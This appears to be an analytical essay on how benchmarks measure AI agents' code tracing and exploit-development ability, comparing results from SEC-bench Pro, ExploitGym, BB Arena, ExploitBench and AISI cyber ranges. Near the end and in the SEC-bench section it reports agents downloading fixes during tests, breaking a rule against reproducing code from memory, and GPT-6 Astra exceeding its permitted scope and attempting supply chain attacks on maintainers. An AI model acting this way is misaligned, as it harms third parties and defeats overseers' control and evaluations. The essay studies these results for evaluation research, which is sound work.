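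Tools also reduce the number of steps a model must get right in a row. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes a 100-step trace without error only 37 per cent of the time. With a debugger, it can check its work every ten steps and redo any stretch it got wrong. It gets a ten-step stretch right about 90 per cent of the time, so it needs about 11 attempts to finish all ten. This assumes that the check reveals every mistake and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

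The best way to measure how much tools help is to give the same models the same questions with and without them. ICALL-BENCH comes close to doing this, and Claude Opus 5 did much better on it with tools than without. But those tools only let the model inspect the code, so the comparison doesn't show how much running the program helps. A better experiment would ask each question three times: with no tools, with tools for reading the code, and with permission to run the program.

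### Code that won't run

One reply to the objection is that some code can't be run. `export` can't run as it stands, because the nine lines don't include `clean` or `read_file`. An agent could write substitutes, but the result would depend on its guess about what `clean` does.

This obstacle is shrinking. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from old vulnerabilities in web browsers and the Linux kernel. Each vulnerability needed its own version of the source code, compiler settings and supporting software. They considered it infeasible to recreate hundreds of these environments by hand, so they had coding agents do it.

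Unaided tracing still matters, because some code is hard to get running. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) started with 403 candidate vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and kept the 185 for which the researchers could build the old version and reproduce the flaw. Any benchmark that grades by running programs leaves out those that nobody could get running, so its scores don't measure how agents handle them.

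### One run covers one input

Another reply is that a run shows what happens on one input, while a reviewer needs to know what happens on all of them. This reply is weak for `export`, which has only four combinations of user and `kind`, so an agent could try them all in a second.

Nobody can test every input to a large program, but fuzzing can test a huge number by generating them automatically and watching for crashes. SEC-bench Pro forbids fuzzing so that success depends on reasoning about the code, which implies that mass testing can sometimes replace reasoning. But fuzzing can't establish that a program is safe. Even 24 hours of it could miss some of the function calls in ICALL-BENCH. The impossibility of testing everything is therefore a stronger argument for unaided tracing when the task is to rule out a flaw than when the agent needs only one way in.

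### Choosing what to run

The most convincing argument that unaided tracing still matters is that an agent that can run the code still has to choose the inputs and interpret the results. In SEC-bench Pro, every agent could run the program as often as its time limit allowed. These are the results for five of the six models on the 103 V8 tasks.

| Model | Test runs | Tasks solved | Solved per 100 runs |
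|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,563 | 49 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,038 | 36 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4,242 | 23 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 2,017 | 2 | 0.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1,877 | 0 | 0.0 |

Being able to run code evidently isn't enough, since GLM-5 ran the program more often than GPT-5.5 and solved almost nothing. On the two browser engines, over 95 per cent of the rejected attempts either caused no crash or stopped with an ordinary JavaScript error. But these figures don't separate poor tracing from other causes of failure. A model may choose poor inputs because it misread the code or because it knows little about how browser engines work.

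The results of running code can also be misleading. One ExploitGym task supplied an input that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary version. Someone who ran only the ordinary version might have concluded that the flaw didn't matter. GPT-5.4 worked out which feature of the input was responsible and found a variant that affected the ordinary version.

Two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often stopped early after concluding that a flaw couldn't be exploited. Opus 4.7 used an average of 14 of its 120 minutes and solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Some of the decisions to stop may have been right, since the researchers don't know whether every task has a solution.

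### Finding where a chain broke

The simplest way to grade a long task is to require proof of completion, such as a secret that the agent can obtain only by succeeding. Such proof is hard to fake, but an agent that fails at the last step gets the same score as one that never started.

Graders can give partial credit for milestones. Yan suggests four in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*: finding a flaw, triggering it, running unauthorised code, and achieving an attacker's goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, into 32 steps. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 over all ten. Its seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Claude Opus 4.6's overall average of 16. An average can't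 show whether those seven attempts all stopped at the same obstacle.

Designers also have to plan a route through the task before they can score milestones. Even then, an agent that finds a shortcut may miss milestones it didn't need.

BB Arena tests agents on 100 simulated web applications without showing them the source code. It divides every task into the same four stages, from the first break to the completed attack. A stage counts only if the application's own checker detected the action and the agent's record contains the matching proof. An application counts as solved only if the agent proves all four stages. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the ranking with 22 applications solved and 178 stages proved.

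The solved applications account for 88 of those rungs, which leaves 90 spread over the other 78 applications. Opus 5 might have reached the third rung in 30 of those 78 and no rung in the other 48, or it might have stopped at the first or second rung in all 78. The totals fit both patterns, which would be very different weaknesses. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4 Max each proved 132 rungs, but Kimi solved 12 applications and Qwen solved nine.

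*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses a finer ladder of 16 capabilities for 41 vulnerabilities in V8. Automatic checks with fresh random values test most of the capabilities, so an agent can't just claim to have them. Publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and often made it crash, but almost never got full control. A pass-or-fail score for full control would have made most of them look equally incapable. However, a capability stays credited even if the agent loses it in later attempts, so an agent might demonstrate several capabilities separately without being able to combine them.

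Even a detailed ladder of stages shows only where an agent stopped. The agent could have misread a condition, lacked knowledge it needed, run out of time or refused to continue.

### SEC-bench Pro

SEC-bench Pro, from May 2026, has 344 tasks: 103 on V8, 104 on SpiderMonkey (the JavaScript engine in Firefox) and 137 on the Linux kernel. Each comes from a public report with an input that triggers the flaw and a link to the fix. Lee and colleagues kept a task only if the input caused the expected error in the rebuilt vulnerable version but not in the fixed version.

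The agent gets the source code, the paths it should examine, the type of vulnerability, the type of error to produce and a way to test its attempts, but not the original input or the location of the root cause. It has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw. Because the agent is told which paths to examine, the task tests its ability to work out how to reach a flaw more than its ability to decide where to look.

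The grader runs each attempt on the vulnerable version of the program, the same version with the fix, and the latest version. A language model then judges from the results whether the attempt triggered the intended flaw. For the final scores, the researchers also checked by hand every attempt it had accepted and every rejected attempt that had crashed the vulnerable version.

The table compares the final scores with those under two simpler rules. The first accepts any crash of the vulnerable version, and the second also requires the fixed version to run cleanly.

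| Agent and model | Any crash | Crash, then clean after fix | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 242 | 110 | 201 (58.4%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 160 | 80 | 134 (39.0%) |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 140 | 76 | 106 (30.8%) |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 16 | 13 | 13 (3.8%) |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 17 | 7 | 8 (2.3%) |
| OpenCode, MiniMax M2.5 | 6 | 3 | 2 (0.6%) |

The first rule is too generous because a program can crash for unrelated reasons. The second, which resembles the rule in CyberGym, is too strict. It rejects a valid attempt if the fixed version still has a related fault or exits in an unusual way, and it rejected 204 of the 464 successes. On V8, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 49 tasks to 23, but under the strict rule the result would have been 18 to 17. The language model did much better than either rule, accepting 455 attempts, four of them wrongly, and missing 13 successes.

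Like `export`, the Linux tasks depend on which user makes the request. In earlier runs, the grader ran every attempt with an administrator's privileges. When the researchers replayed the attempts as an ordinary user, 49 of GPT-5.5's 73 successes failed on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to reach. In the final runs, which enforced the right privileges, GPT-5.5 solved 78 of 98 such tasks, so it could usually work within an ordinary user's privileges when the test required it.

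In the earlier runs, Codex could also use the internet, and it sometimes downloaded the fix or the original triggering input. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs and 106 in the final offline runs, though the new privilege rules also affected the difference. Lee and colleagues describe offline reruns only for Linux, so such downloads may have raised the browser scores.

GPT-5.5 solved 77 per cent of the Linux tasks but only 48 per cent of those on V8 and 44 per cent of those on SpiderMonkey, which are both JavaScript engines. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to how directly an input reaches the flaw. A program calls the kernel through a well-defined interface, but JavaScript code affects the engine indirectly, through how the engine compiles and optimises it. This fits the idea that long chains of cause and effect are hard to follow, although the models may also know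 Linux better.

Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks. It solved 73 per cent of those it finished, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-5.5. The tasks Opus 4.6 finished were probably easier on average, so its higher rate doesn't mean it would have outperformed GPT-5.5 with more time.

OpenAI has since used SEC-bench Pro to evaluate GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6. Current agents would probably score well above 58 per cent, given how much OpenAI's models have improved on other security tests.

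### ExploitGym

ExploitGym starts roughly where SEC-bench Pro stops. The agent already has an input that triggers a known flaw, and has two hours to show, by retrieving a secret, that the flaw would let an attacker run unauthorised code. A second agent then reads the record and judges whether the first used the intended flaw. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel.

With standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, but only 157 and 120 of these, respectively, came from the intended flaw. In the other cases, the agents had usually found a more useful flaw nearby. That may be more impressive, but it doesn't show how serious the original flaw is, which a defender might want to know. When the researchers switched the defences back on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved, Mythos Preview solved 45 again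 and GPT-5.5 solved 21.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 42.4 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's published figures. That is much higher than Mythos Preview's 17.5 per cent (157 successes), though the two tests may have used different conditions.

### Refusals, harnesses and time limits

The ExploitGym results come from models with their safety filters turned off, though GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23. GPT-5.5 scored 120 under these conditions. When the researchers turned OpenAI's usual filters back on, it solved nothing, and in 88 per cent of cases the filters blocked it before it had used any tools. The score of 120 is closer to what the model can do, though a member of the public could expect a result closer to zero.

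Refusals also affect rankings. BB Arena leaves out 11 of its 31 configurations because safety refusals stopped them in more than ten applications, so its leader is the best of only the remaining 20. Lee and colleagues used Opus 4.6 in SEC-bench Pro because safeguards blocked newer Claude models in their setup.

The harness, the software that runs the model, can make a difference near the limit of a model's ability. BB Arena uses one harness for every model, while SEC-bench Pro pairs the models with different coding agents. Lee and Brumley tried both approaches. GPT-5.5 came close to full control on one V8 flaw in their uniform harness and gained full control in OpenAI's own harness. It didn't gain full control on any other flaw in either harness, so the better harness didn't make up for the ability the model lacked.

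Lee and Brumley limit agents to 300 turns instead of a fixed time, because a time limit penalises models with slow servers. They point out that the number of turns in ExploitGym varied about eightfold between models. But much of that variation comes from Opus 4.7 giving up early. Per minute, the fastest model made only about 2.6 times as many calls as the slowest.

### What the best agents can do now

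The strongest current result comes from Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would still succeed in every run in about one in 20 sets of 12 runs, so 12 out of 12 does not prove perfect reliability.

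The agents' only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and it was smaller and tidier than most real ones. A misconfigured router also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result still shows that these models can complete a long attack, but an alert defender might have stopped some of the runs.

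Real products are still harder for models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 30 per cent of the medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When a test runs out of room

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them or show progress. Zero Energy was saturated the first time it was used. The two Astra models have identical success rates but still differ in time and cost, with GPT-6 Astra's median run taking 42.6 hours.

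Test builders now struggle to keep ahead of the models. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Zero Energy took five months to build, long enough for that task length to double at the rate estimated in February.

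A perfect score doesn't mean a model has mastered the skill. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 of 41 flaws in May. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent by September. The two scores may not cover the same tasks, because MindFort's *how good is gpt 6 astra for cybersecurity* describes a set of only 20 flaws. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 per cent. It may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit.

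### End-to-end success and the three skills

An agent that gets `export` to return a forbidden file has found a route from source to sink that avoids the cleaning step. But it may have done so by trying all four combinations, without noticing what is wrong with line 7. It also needs to find only one route, while a reviewer needs to find them all. SEC-bench Pro and ExploitGym give no credit for correctly reporting that code is safe, which many models do badly when tested on pairs of vulnerable and patched code.

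Success is weaker evidence about tracing. An agent that solves a long task must have understood enough of the system's behaviour to choose its next experiment, but it may have learned most of what it needed from running the code rather than tracing it, so its score doesn't measure how well it would do on code that it can only read.

It is weaker still for following instructions. Zero Energy gave the agents an objective, not a long list of restrictions. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 obtained 90 of its 210 secrets through a flaw other than the one it had been given. GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by breaking a rule against reproducing code from memory, and Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its permitted scope in independent tests.

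Comparing tests that begin at different stages can narrow down where agents have trouble. GPT-5.5 triggered 77 per cent of the Linux flaws in SEC-bench Pro, but solved only 11 per cent of the Linux tasks in ExploitGym, where it started with a triggering input. The two tests use different flaws, and some may not be exploitable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that triggering a flaw was not the model's main difficulty. Researchers could test whether tracing was the main difficulty by giving the agent correct values for the program's state at the point where it got stuck and seeing whether it then finished.
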